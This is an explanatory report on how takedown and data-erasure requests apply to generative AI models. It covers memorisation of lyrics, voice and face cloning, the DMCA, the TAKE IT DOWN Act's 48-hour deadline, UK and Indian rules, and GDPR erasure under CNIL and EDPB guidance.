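# Response deadlines for takedown requests aimed at generative models

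## What a takedown request asks of a generative model

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. A takedown request is a demand by a person or rights holder that a company remove something or stop a model from producing it. People have sent such requests to websites for decades, and many laws set a response deadline, the time within which the recipient of a valid request must take a required step. Requests aimed at models are newer and go to the provider, the company that offers the model or a service built on it. They often use the same "take it down" wording as the older requests.

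For a hosted file, that wording is clear enough. Hosts make plenty of mistakes in deciding what to delete, but they know what deleting it would involve. A photo on a website has an address, so the host can look at it, delete it and check that it has gone. If other users have uploaded the same photo, the host can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, and search for matches.

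In a text file stored on a computer, one can point to the 1s and 0s that make up the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that this is generally impossible for a model, and that even the people who build one typically don't know what it has retained or where. A provider therefore has to work out what a takedown request would change in the model before it can begin making changes.

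Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a singer finds that users of an online video service are making clips of her face and voice performing songs she never recorded, and she asks the service to stop imitating her. In the second, a music publisher finds that a chatbot recites one of its song lyrics to anyone who asks, and it asks the chatbot's provider to make that stop. The second case closely resembles a real one, in which GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that a prompt as simple as a request for a song's chorus was enough to get the words out of ChatGPT.

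### Where the material can sit

Contested material can be in the training data, the model's weights, the system around the model, or outputs that users have already published.

Training data are the files from which a developer builds a model. A provider that still has them can delete a lyric from them much as a website would, but this does not change a model that already exists. The provider also has to decide what the request covers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a request to remove someone's photos should cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photos and those with the person in the background. A lyric raises a similar problem, since fan sites and reviews may quote it too.

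A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it produces. Any trace of the lyric in them is much harder to find.

Users rarely deal with the weights alone, because a commercial service adds other software, such as filters, web search and databases from which it fetches documents. The chatbot may recite the lyric because it has just looked the words up on the web, in which case changing the weights would not stop it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can mistakenly believe a model contains data about them when another component supplied it. If that component is a database attached by a third party, the request has to go to that third party. Lemley and Cooper point out that a filter may also hold back text that the weights still contain, so a chatbot's refusal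 to recite a lyric is weak evidence that the lyric has gone.

Finally, the clips of the singer that users have already posted elsewhere are again hosted files, so they are well suited to notice and takedown, the legal scheme in which a host must remove identified material after receiving a valid notice. But the company that runs the generator may have no control over the sites where the clips appear. Blocking new clips leaves the old ones online, and users can make more if the sites only remove the old ones.

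A Munich court made similar distinctions in July 2026, in a second case brought by GEMA, against the music generator Suno. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the order separately bars Suno from reproducing six musical works for training, storing them as parameters in the model, offering that model in Germany and distributing the outputs.

### How training leaves traces in the weights

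A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of repetitions, the model uses these weights to assign a probability to every possible next token. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon". This process doesn't require the model to keep any particular sentence from the training data intact.

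Some passages of training material remain stored in a model's weights in a form that someone can recover. This storage is memorisation, and researchers call the recovery extraction. A model has memorised a passage when, at each step, it gives the original's next token a far higher probability than the alternatives.

If the chatbot picks each token at random according to its probability, and the right token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, it reproduces a 50-token stretch of the lyric correctly with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.6. At 0.9 per step, the probability falls to about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. At 0.5, it is practically zero. The same chatbot can therefore recite the lyric to one user and garble it for the next, with no change in its weights.

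Memorisation also varies widely between works. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download, run and modify its weights). Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, a 99.2% match. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and the model wrote plausible new prose instead. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, so a hit song is probably a better candidate than an obscure one. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, hold that all generative models memorise some portion of their training data. The size of that portion is much less certain. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and caution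 that the figures depend heavily on the experiment.

A failed extraction doesn't prove that the passage is absent from the model, since another prompt might have worked. A successful one can also mislead, because a short match may be a coincidence and a match of any length doesn't count if the prompt supplied the words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum for a valid match as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. This minimum works better for books than for songs, because a chorus can easily be shorter. The Munich court in the OpenAI case found it enough to compare the original lyrics with what simple prompts produced.

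Courts disagree about whether a memorised work amounts to a copy inside the model. The Munich court held that it does in both GEMA cases, though the OpenAI judgment was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). An English court held the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case brought by Getty Images. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that reconstructing training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider how easily someone can extract the work. Whether the model contains a copy affects what a publisher can demand. A filter would leave any copy in the weights in the provider's possession, but if the weights contain no copy, the publisher may be able to demand only that the model stop reciting the work.

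### Why a model can imitate someone it never trained on

The singer might assume that the service can imitate her only because its model trained on her pictures and recordings, which was a fair assumption for early image generators. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed 200 to 600 training images of a face or an art style to imitate it. By that estimate, a person with a few dozen photos online was fairly safe from imitation through a text prompt alone. The paper uses "imitation" for new pictures in which a face is recognisable, and "memorisation" for the reproduction of a particular training image.

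That protection no longer exists. One way around it is to train an existing model further on a small set of photos of the person. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with methods that need no further training. In these, a separate network, the encoder, turns an uploaded photo into a list of numbers that describe the face. The generator then combines those numbers with the user's text prompt to draw the same face in a new scene, without any change to its weights.

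Voices work in a similar way. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model that can reduce a recording to 192 numbers representing the speaker, then read out any text in that voice, in real time, on a laptop or smartphone. Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SoulX-Singer*, tested a singing system on 50 singers whose voices were absent from its training data, using a short sample of each voice and lyrics and melodies from other recordings.

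The video service could delete every recording of the singer from its training data, train a new model from scratch, and still produce her voice when a user uploads a clip of it. If the service has kept earlier uploads, or numbers computed from them, it can delete those, but users can upload the clip again. The useful changes are to what the service accepts from users and what it returns to them. These changes work only when users access the model through a company's service. The weights of ZONOS3-Mini are public, so people can run it on their own laptops, where nobody else can filter what goes in or comes out.

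### Three kinds of request

Requests about a likeness ask the provider to stop making digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The singer objects to every clip that is recognisably her, including ones that nobody has made yet, so no list of files could define what she wants. An automatic check also needs something to compare new clips with. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to contain information about Spiderman to catch him. Similarly, the service may only be able to stop imitating the singer if it keeps a record of her face and voice.

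Personal data requests cover any information about an identifiable person, such as a home address. In Europe, they often rely on the right to erasure, which under data protection law lets people have their personal data deleted in certain cases. The person asks the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, to delete the information, correct it or stop revealing it.

False statements fit this scheme badly. If a chatbot tells users that a living person has died or has committed a crime, the claim may appear nowhere in the training data. The model may have generated it from patterns in text about other people, in which case there is no record to erase, and the person needs the output to stop. The CNIL uses both examples to explain that providers should weigh the harm to the individual against the cost of a remedy. Deleting true information may not be enough either. Bogen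 and colleagues note that a model could still generate a phone number after retraining on data without it.

Requests about protected works ask the provider to stop reproducing a text, image, recording or character. Verbatim text is the easiest case because software can compare the output with the original, although some of the lyrics in GEMA's tests came out slightly altered. Characters are harder. Bogen and colleagues note that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data includes personal photos from places like Disney World. A request to block an artist's style may go further than the law does, since copyright protects a particular expression and leaves ideas free for others to use. A filter broad enough to block the style would probably also block a lot of lawful work.

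One complaint can belong to more than one of these groups. The singer's recordings are protected works, and her face and voice may count as personal data, so a single letter from her could trigger several response deadlines.

### What a deadline can measure

Response deadlines vary widely, from hours or days for some hosted files to between one and three months under European data protection law. They also apply to different events, and at least five events between a request's arrival and its final resolution could have a deadline.

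| Event | The singer and the video service | The publisher and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The service confirms that it has her request | The provider confirms receipt and asks which prompts produced the lyric |
| Decision | The service checks her identity, then agrees to act or refuses with reasons | The provider checks who owns the lyric, finds out whether the weights or a web search supplied it, and gives its answer |
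| Interim block | The service rejects prompts that contain her name | A filter stops answers that match the lyric |
| Lasting fix | The service compares uploads and finished clips with her face and voice | The provider changes the weights or trains a new model without the lyric |
| Proof | Testers upload various clips of her and get no imitation back | Testers switch off the filter and web search, ask for the lyric in many ways and don't get it |

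Deciding is the only slow part of taking down a hosted file. A single deletion then blocks access and removes the material, and anyone can confirm it by visiting the address. With a model, blocking the material, removing it and confirming the removal can happen months apart. The CNIL allows a provider that cannot retrain within the time allowed for an answer to use filters until the next training run. A provider could therefore meet a deadline for answering the publisher without changing the model's weights.

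The singer's case may move faster because a lasting fix doesn't require changing the model's weights. But the service has to keep running the check for as long as people can upload clips of her.

Confirming that the chatbot no longer recites the 50-token passage is likely to be the slowest step for the publisher. If the chatbot still recites it once in 200 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times would not see the passage in about six out of ten such tests.

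## Deadlines for removing copies hosted online

The singer and the publisher can use laws written for websites to remove clips of the singer from other sites and the publisher's lyric from fan pages. The older laws call for a host to act quickly but set no deadline in hours. Several newer ones, mostly about intimate images, allow two days or less.

### Notices without a fixed deadline

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, has the best-known notice and takedown scheme. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17* that responding to a notice is voluntary, but a host that follows the procedure gains a "safe harbor", meaning it owes copyright owners no damages for what its users upload.

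If the publisher finds its lyric on a fan site, its notice to the host must identify the lyric, give enough information for the host to find the page, and include contact details and a signature. The publisher must also state that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that it has the right to act for the copyright owner. One notice can cover several works on the same site, but the host must be able to locate the copies, so the publisher often has to list web addresses.

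Once a notice with all these parts arrives, the host must act "expeditiously" to remove the page or disable access to it. What counts as expeditious depends on the host's type and size, and the Copyright Office expects larger hosts to be faster. The host then tells the person who posted the lyric. That person can contest the removal by sending a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must put the page back between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the publisher has gone to court by then.

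A mistaken notice can keep a lawful page offline for two to three weeks, even if its owner objects at once. That delay would matter for a campaign video in the last week before an election, though it may not matter much for a fan site. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the other side's losses and legal fees.

Each notice also covers only particular copies, so if another fan posts the same lyric next month, the publisher needs to send another notice. The singer may not be able to use the procedure, because only a copyright owner or an authorised agent can send a notice, and appearing in a picture doesn't make someone its owner. She might be able to use it for a clip that contains one of her own recordings, but probably not for a generated clip of a song she never recorded.

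DMCA notices are also poorly suited to chatbots. A notice must enable the host to locate specific material, and an answer that the chatbot hasn't written yet has no location. Also, the safe harbour for hosting concerns material that a service stores at a user's direction. A fan page fits that description much better than weights that the provider trained itself.

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't set a deadline in hours either, but it covers any content that is illegal under EU or national law, so the singer could use it wherever national law protects her face or voice. Article 16 requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content electronically. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, name the sender and include a statement of good faith. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result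 without undue delay. If a careful host could tell from the notice, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal, it must act expeditiously or risk losing its protection from liability.

When a host removes a post, it gives the poster a statement of reasons. On all but the smallest platforms, the poster has at least six months to complain to the platform for free and can take the dispute to an independent body. People whose notices the platform rejected have the same options. Unlike the DMCA, the EU law doesn't provide for automatic restoration after a set number of days, so getting material restored depends heavily on how well the platform handles complaints.

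### 48 hours for intimate images

On 19 May 2025, President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a US federal law on nude and sexually explicit images published without consent. Its criminal penalties for people who publish such images took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The Act wouldn't help the singer with clips that merely show her performing. Those are closer to the subject of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

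If someone posts an intimate clip of her, she or a person she authorises can send the platform a written request. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the clip, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent. She doesn't have to swear to any of it. The platform must remove the clip as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. Within the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, says in its guide for businesses that she doesn't need to report the duplicates herself.

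The 48 hours begin when a platform receives a valid request through its own process, so a form that is hard to find delays the start. The publication Indicator compared these forms and found that they vary a lot. Bluesky placed its option for deepfake nudes under "Adult content" and didn't appear to offer one to people without a profile. Instagram's app had a small note at the bottom of the screen that led to a form outside the app. The FTC suggests letting people report directly from the photo or video, even if they have no account. It also wants platforms to give each request a number and to explain any decision not to remove the content to the person who made the request.

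It is somewhat unclear whether the removal duty covers AI-generated images. The criminal part of the Act deals separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could therefore read the duty as excluding forgeries. It also gives what seems to be the stronger argument, that the duty should include forgeries because the Act defines them as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC tells businesses that the duty covers both.

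### Which services have to comply

The duty applies only to a "covered platform". Under the Act, this means a website, app or other online service that is open to the public and meets one of two conditions. Either its main purpose is to give users a forum for their own material, or offering nonconsensual intimate images, for example by hosting or publishing them, is a regular part of its business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. So are services that mainly offer content they have selected in advance, such as a film site with a comment section, unless their business includes offering nonconsensual intimate images.

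A general-purpose image generator that returns each picture privately to the user who asked for it probably falls outside this definition. It gives users no forum for sharing images with one another, and nonconsensual intimate images are not its regular business. If so, it doesn't need the exemption for preselected content, which fits it poorly because nobody selects its outputs in advance.

This could change if the company adds a public gallery. The privacy specialists Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan read the definition as applying service by service, so the Act may cover a gallery even if sharing pictures is a small part of the company's business. They caution that nobody knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". If the agency treated the generator and the gallery as a single service, the company could argue that people use it primarily to make pictures rather than to share them.

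"Nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, are much more likely to be covered platforms. On 20 May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer them, because the companies appeared to have no removal process. FTC staff wrote that they had "reason to believe" each recipient was a covered platform, but they did not make a formal determination. They quoted both conditions without saying which applied. The condition about a company's regular business seems to fit better, given what these tools are for.

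A nudify company might still object that sending a picture to the person who ordered it isn't publishing. The removal duty concerns images "published on the covered platform", and the Act doesn't define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service, a court could use the ordinary meaning, making something known to the public. But at least one federal court, in a case about a different section of the same communications law, interpreted publishing to include Twitter's direct messages.

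A social network with a built-in generator is easier to classify, because it is primarily a forum. If a user makes an intimate picture of the singer and posts it there, or the network's chatbot posts one in a public reply, the network must remove the picture and its known identical copies within 48 hours of her request. The network doesn't have to stop the generator from making another picture. If a new picture shows her in a different pose, it isn't an identical copy, so she would have to find it and send a new request.

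### Enforcement since May 2026

A platform that does not reasonably comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act also lets the FTC pursue non-profit organisations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline. One was X, where users had recently used the built-in chatbot Grok to generate sexualised pictures of real people.

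The letters to nudify companies went out a day after enforcement began and gave recipients 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the federal government's steps up to mid-June, and the only ones aimed at platforms are the two rounds of letters and the complaints website. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked people to report platforms that had done nothing after 48 hours. No lawsuit or fine against a platform under the removal duty appears to be public so far.

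If the FTC sues, the platform may rely on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many kinds of liability for hosting other people's content. Congress didn't specify how the removal duty relates to that protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, a platform could argue that the protection still applies, and the FTC could respond that the newer law implicitly overrides it.

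The Act's criminal provisions target the people who publish the images. Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026) describes the first conviction under them, in April 2026, of an Ohio man who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models to make and distribute sexual images of women and minors. A block by any one provider would have made little difference, since he had so many other tools available.

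### Deadlines in the UK and India

The UK has also settled on 48 hours. According to *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from a Home Office minister to Lord Davies of Gower (Hanson, 2026), platforms must remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and search services must drop them from their results in the same time. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duty with its powers under the Online Safety Act, which include fines of up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. For a large platform, that could be far more than the American penalties.

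The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*), although duties in British Acts often start later than the Act itself. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the final version also requires companies to prevent people from uploading the images again. The American Act has no such requirement. Individuals can face criminal liability for failing to comply with the British duty, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

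India allows much less time. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued amended rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, effective ten days later, according to the law firm JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). Social media platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove or disable content after a government or court order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026), an explainer carried by LexisNexis, reports that deadlines overall fell from 24–36 hours to two or three for all content, not only AI-generated posts.

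The two-hour limit presumably applies to intimate images. India's 2021 rules gave platforms 24 hours to act on an individual's complaint about such images, and the same provision covered impersonation, including "artificially morphed" pictures. If only the deadline has changed, the singer may be able to use the two-hour limit against clips that aren't sexual.

India's three-hour deadline and America's 48-hour deadline cover different work. When an Indian platform receives a court order, a judge has already considered the material, and the platform mainly has to find it and take it down. An American platform that receives a request from a stranger must also decide within the 48 hours whether the request is valid. A government order falls somewhere in between, because an official has looked at the post but may also be the person it criticises.

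### Why a host can act within hours

A host can work this quickly because the request gives the file's location. The file is also the same for every user, so a reviewer can watch exactly what the singer complained about. The host can hide the clip immediately and restore it later if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

The host finds duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints. The simplest type comes from a standard formula such as SHA-256, which gives identical files the same code, so a computer can search a very large collection for matches almost instantly. But if someone changes a single pixel, the code changes completely and the search misses the copy.

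Perceptual hashing avoids this problem by computing the fingerprint from what a picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down, and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows give 64 ones and zeros. A resized or slightly recompressed copy produces nearly the same 64 digits, so the host might treat two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in ten or fewer digits.

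A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. If the digits for unrelated pictures were random, two pictures would differ in ten or fewer digits about once in 100 million comparisons, so a platform that checked one fingerprint against a billion pictures would get around ten false matches. The real number would probably be higher, since photos resemble one another more than random digits do. Someone should therefore review the matches before the platform deletes them, which takes up some of the 48 hours.

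It isn't clear how much of this the American law requires. A cropped copy is arguably not an "identical" one, and Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is also uncertain. The firm still advises platforms to consider whether their tools, including perceptual hashing, are good enough. The FTC recommends using fingerprints to stop people from reposting removed images. It also encourages platforms to share the fingerprints through StopNCII.org, which serves adults, or a similar service for minors run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other platforms can block the same images. According to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, the British government wants to go further and have several platforms remove an image after a person reports it once.

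A service that runs a generator has none of these advantages, because the next clip of the singer has no address until a user makes it, and its fingerprint won't match that of any earlier clip. The service has to recognise her face or voice instead, which is harder and less reliable than recognising a file.

### The dispute over 48 hours

Critics of the American law expect platforms to remove a lot of lawful material because of it. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Gizmodo that the law gives powerful people a new way to manipulate platforms into removing speech those people dislike. A platform with only two days to act might rely on the request alone, so someone could get a critical post removed by reporting it as an intimate image. McKinney also pointed to President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself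 because, he said, nobody gets treated worse online.

The penalties make this worry more plausible. A platform risks a fine of $53,088 for wrongly leaving an image up, but very little for wrongly removing one. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it later proves lawful, as long as the removal rests on facts or circumstances that make the unlawful publication "apparent". But the Act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice process, and it doesn't require the person who complained to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. People still send faulty notices under the DMCA, which has both safeguards.

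Courts may have to decide whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those rulings are only a partial guide, because the removal duty is the main difference between the federal Act and the state laws.

Supporters of the short deadline reply that intimate images do most of their damage early. In an FTC video message, Ferguson argues that they "can spread quickly and cause real harm", including when AI has generated them. Removing the original doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded, so every hour of delay matters. A lawful picture taken down for a few days, by contrast, can usually be restored. The argument would be stronger with figures on how fast such images spread. If they often spread within a few hours,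 as supporters believe, 48 hours is too long for many victims, which is IBTimes UK's objection to the British rule.

Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, told Gizmodo that victims still have to find, document and report the images themselves, which can be traumatic. A shorter deadline wouldn't spare them that work, but matching new uploads against shared fingerprints would, at least for copies of an image that someone has already reported.

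Over-removal also has less to do with the length of the deadline than with the lack of a right to object. Congress could add that right and keep the 48-hour deadline. It shouldn't copy the DMCA's version, which would put an intimate image back online 10 to 14 business days after an objection unless the victim went to court. A platform could instead keep the image down while a reviewer considers the objection. Platforms can already do this, and Orrick advises them to tell both the person who complained and the person who posted the image what they decided.

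## Erasure requests under data protection law

Data protection law gives companies more time to respond than the laws on intimate images do, but it can apply to a model as well as to hosted copies. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A music publisher usually can't use it to get lyrics removed, because a song lyric isn't information about a person.

Suppose the singer discovers that a chatbot gives out her home address, and she asks its provider to erase it.

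### What has to happen within a month

Article 12 of the GDPR requires a provider to tell a person who requests erasure what it has done about the request "without undue delay", and no later than one month after receiving it. The provider can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has many requests to handle, but it must tell the person within the first month why it needs the extension. A provider that receives a request on 10 March has until 10 April to answer, or until 10 June with an extension. If it decides not to act, it must say so within the first month, explain why, and mention that the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

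These dates all concern the reply. Article 17, which creates the duty to erase, also requires action "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. This hardly matters for a customer database, where a company can delete a record and confirm it the same day. But a chatbot's provider might reply within the one-month deadline that it has deleted the address from its training data and will train a new model in eight months. The singer could still argue that eight months is an undue delay.

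She may be able to get some protection in the meantime. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask a company, in certain cases, to restrict its use of their data, which means keeping the data but not otherwise using it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, suggests a restriction in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) when a company needs time to decide whether to grant an erasure request. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is probably a filter that stops it from giving out the address.

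### When erasure applies and when a company may refuse

The right to erasure applies only on certain grounds. The EDPB counts six:

- the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose
- the person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data
- the person successfully objects to the use of the data
- the company processed the data unlawfully
- EU or national law requires the company to erase the data
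- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Developers who collect web pages for training rarely ask for consent, so the singer would most likely base the request on an objection or on unlawful processing.

The right to object, in Article 21, applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets it use personal data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The singer has to give reasons connected with her own situation, such as a stalker who has turned up at her door. The provider must then stop using the address unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. Putting the burden on the provider helps her, but the test still involves weighing one interest against another.

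Once someone has established that a company processed personal data unlawfully, an erasure request does not require weighing the person's interests against the company's. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives the example of a person who points out that a training dataset contains sensitive data about them, such as health records, that no exemption allowed the company to use.

Even with a valid ground, the singer's request may fail if one of five exceptions applies. A company can keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. The exception for expression and information may well cover a chatbot's answers about her career, but it would be a weak defence for giving out her address. Article 12 also allows companies to refuse requests that are "manifestly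 unfounded or excessive".

None of the GDPR's five exceptions to the right to erasure mentions the cost of erasing data. Elsewhere, the GDPR does excuse a company that erases data from telling other recipients if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The lack of a similar exception for erasure matters because the surest way to remove an address from a model is to train it again, which can be expensive.

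### Whether the model itself contains personal data

If the weights contain no personal data, the singer's request covers the training files and the chatbot's answers, but there is nothing in the model to erase. National authorities disagreed in 2024 about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, because the weights record relationships between fragments of words and contain no information about particular people. It said people could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On that view, a provider that filters out the singer's address might not have to do anything more.

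In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even though nobody can read it there directly. Whether the model counts as anonymous depends on whether someone could extract that information.

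The opinion treats some models as never anonymous, because their purpose is to provide data about the people in their training material. One example is a generative model that a developer has trained further on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. If the video service had built a model of the singer's voice this way, it could not claim that the model falls outside the GDPR.

For other models, the provider has to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the model, or to obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant", given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, but it sets no numerical threshold. A chatbot that produces the singer's address once in 200 attempts would surely fail, since a determined stalker can ask 200 times.

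The same model might pass an authority's assessment if it is used only inside a company but fail if it is released publicly. A model that only a few employees can query gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than one that anybody can download, so an authority may expect less testing of it. Authorities should also look at how the developer chose and filtered its data sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resists known attacks.

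A provider has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous, because the GDPR wouldn't apply to an anonymous model. But it has to support the claim with documents and tests, and the EDPB expects most models to need a thorough assessment. The CNIL thinks that large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

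The opinion leaves each case to the national authorities, which critics found unhelpful. According to heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*, a German digital industry association complained that the 36-page opinion left essential questions open. Under the opinion, a request from someone in the singer's position may cover the weights, but she could still face a long argument about whether it does.

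### Finding one person in a model

Under the CNIL's guidance of January 2026, the company should first tell the singer whether it has understood her request as concerning the training data, the model or both. This could prevent confusion, since deleting her address from the training data may have no immediate effect on the chatbot.

A company that receives an erasure request has to find the requester's data. If the company still has the training data, the CNIL suggests searching it before checking whether the model has memorised anything about them. Searching billions of web pages is difficult, so the requester may need to supply the addresses of pages that mention them. Someone who appears under a pseudonym could supply a username, and someone in an image dataset could supply a photo.

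Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't need to identify people has no duty to keep training data, or to keep or collect identifying information, just to answer erasure requests. If it can show that it cannot find the person making a request, it may tell them so, but it should also tell them what information would help.

The next step is to test the model. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI have an internal procedure for querying the model with a list of carefully selected prompts. Developers can also ask the person for the prompts that revealed the data, so the singer could send the question that produced her address. A public figure might give the model part of an online biography and see whether it completes the rest. Developers can also run a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular record was in its training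 data.

As with the lyric, testing a model's outputs doesn't settle what it has memorised, whether or not the data appears, so the guidance asks companies to be candid about uncertainty. A company that confirms memorisation should tell the person and, if they asked for a copy of their data, include examples of the outputs. A company that finds nothing but can't rule out memorisation should say so.

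Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, worry that this part of the guidance creates a loophole. The CNIL accepts that companies generally can't identify everything a model has memorised about a person unless the person provides more information, and a company could use that as a standard excuse for refusing requests. The excuse would be weak against the singer, who has a prompt that works, but much stronger against somebody who suspects that a model has memorised their medical history and has never seen it in an answer.

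### Retraining in batches

Once a company has confirmed that the data are in the model, the CNIL regards retraining the model without them as the most effective remedy. The company can collect requests and deal with them all in the next periodic training run instead of retraining for each person.

The CNIL says that the scale of the retraining can justify the GDPR's two-month extension of the response deadline. A company that retrains within three months of a request can therefore include the lasting fix in its final answer. Otherwise, it can use a filter until the next retraining.

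The share of people who would get the lasting fix within the extended deadline of three months depends on how often the company retrains its model. If requests arrive evenly through the year and training is instantaneous, a company that retrains every three months can meet the deadline for everyone, one that retrains every six months for half, and one that retrains once a year for a quarter. In practice, training takes time, and the company has to settle the data before it starts. If a run takes a month, a company that retrains once a year would meet the deadline for only about one person in six. Under the CNIL's approach, then, most people would be protected at first by a filter and only later by a new model.

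A company that relies on a filter must show that it is effective and that users can't get around it. This is a high standard, because people constantly try to bypass such filters. The CNIL also prefers filters to use general rules that stop a chatbot from revealing personal data, rather than a list of people who have complained, because such a list is itself sensitive.

### Refusing because of cost

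The guidance also allows companies to refuse retraining altogether when it would be disproportionate. The assessment weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the burden of retraining, including the computing power, money and staff time required and the environmental impact.

In one of the CNIL's two examples, users get correct answers about the jobs of certain public figures from a large language model that draws on many public sources. One of those figures asks the company to erase their data from the model. The company may in principle reject the request because retraining would be very expensive.

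In the other example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases. The developer didn't make the model anonymous, because that would have made it less useful. A person who hadn't objected to their case being in the training data discovers that certain questions cause the model to reveal how much money they received. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

These outcomes seem reasonable, but the examples differ in several ways. The public figure's information is accurate, public and relevant to a public role, while the insurance settlement is private. The insurance model is also probably much smaller and cheaper to retrain, although the CNIL doesn't say so. It's therefore hard to tell what would happen if a large model that was expensive to retrain revealed something private.

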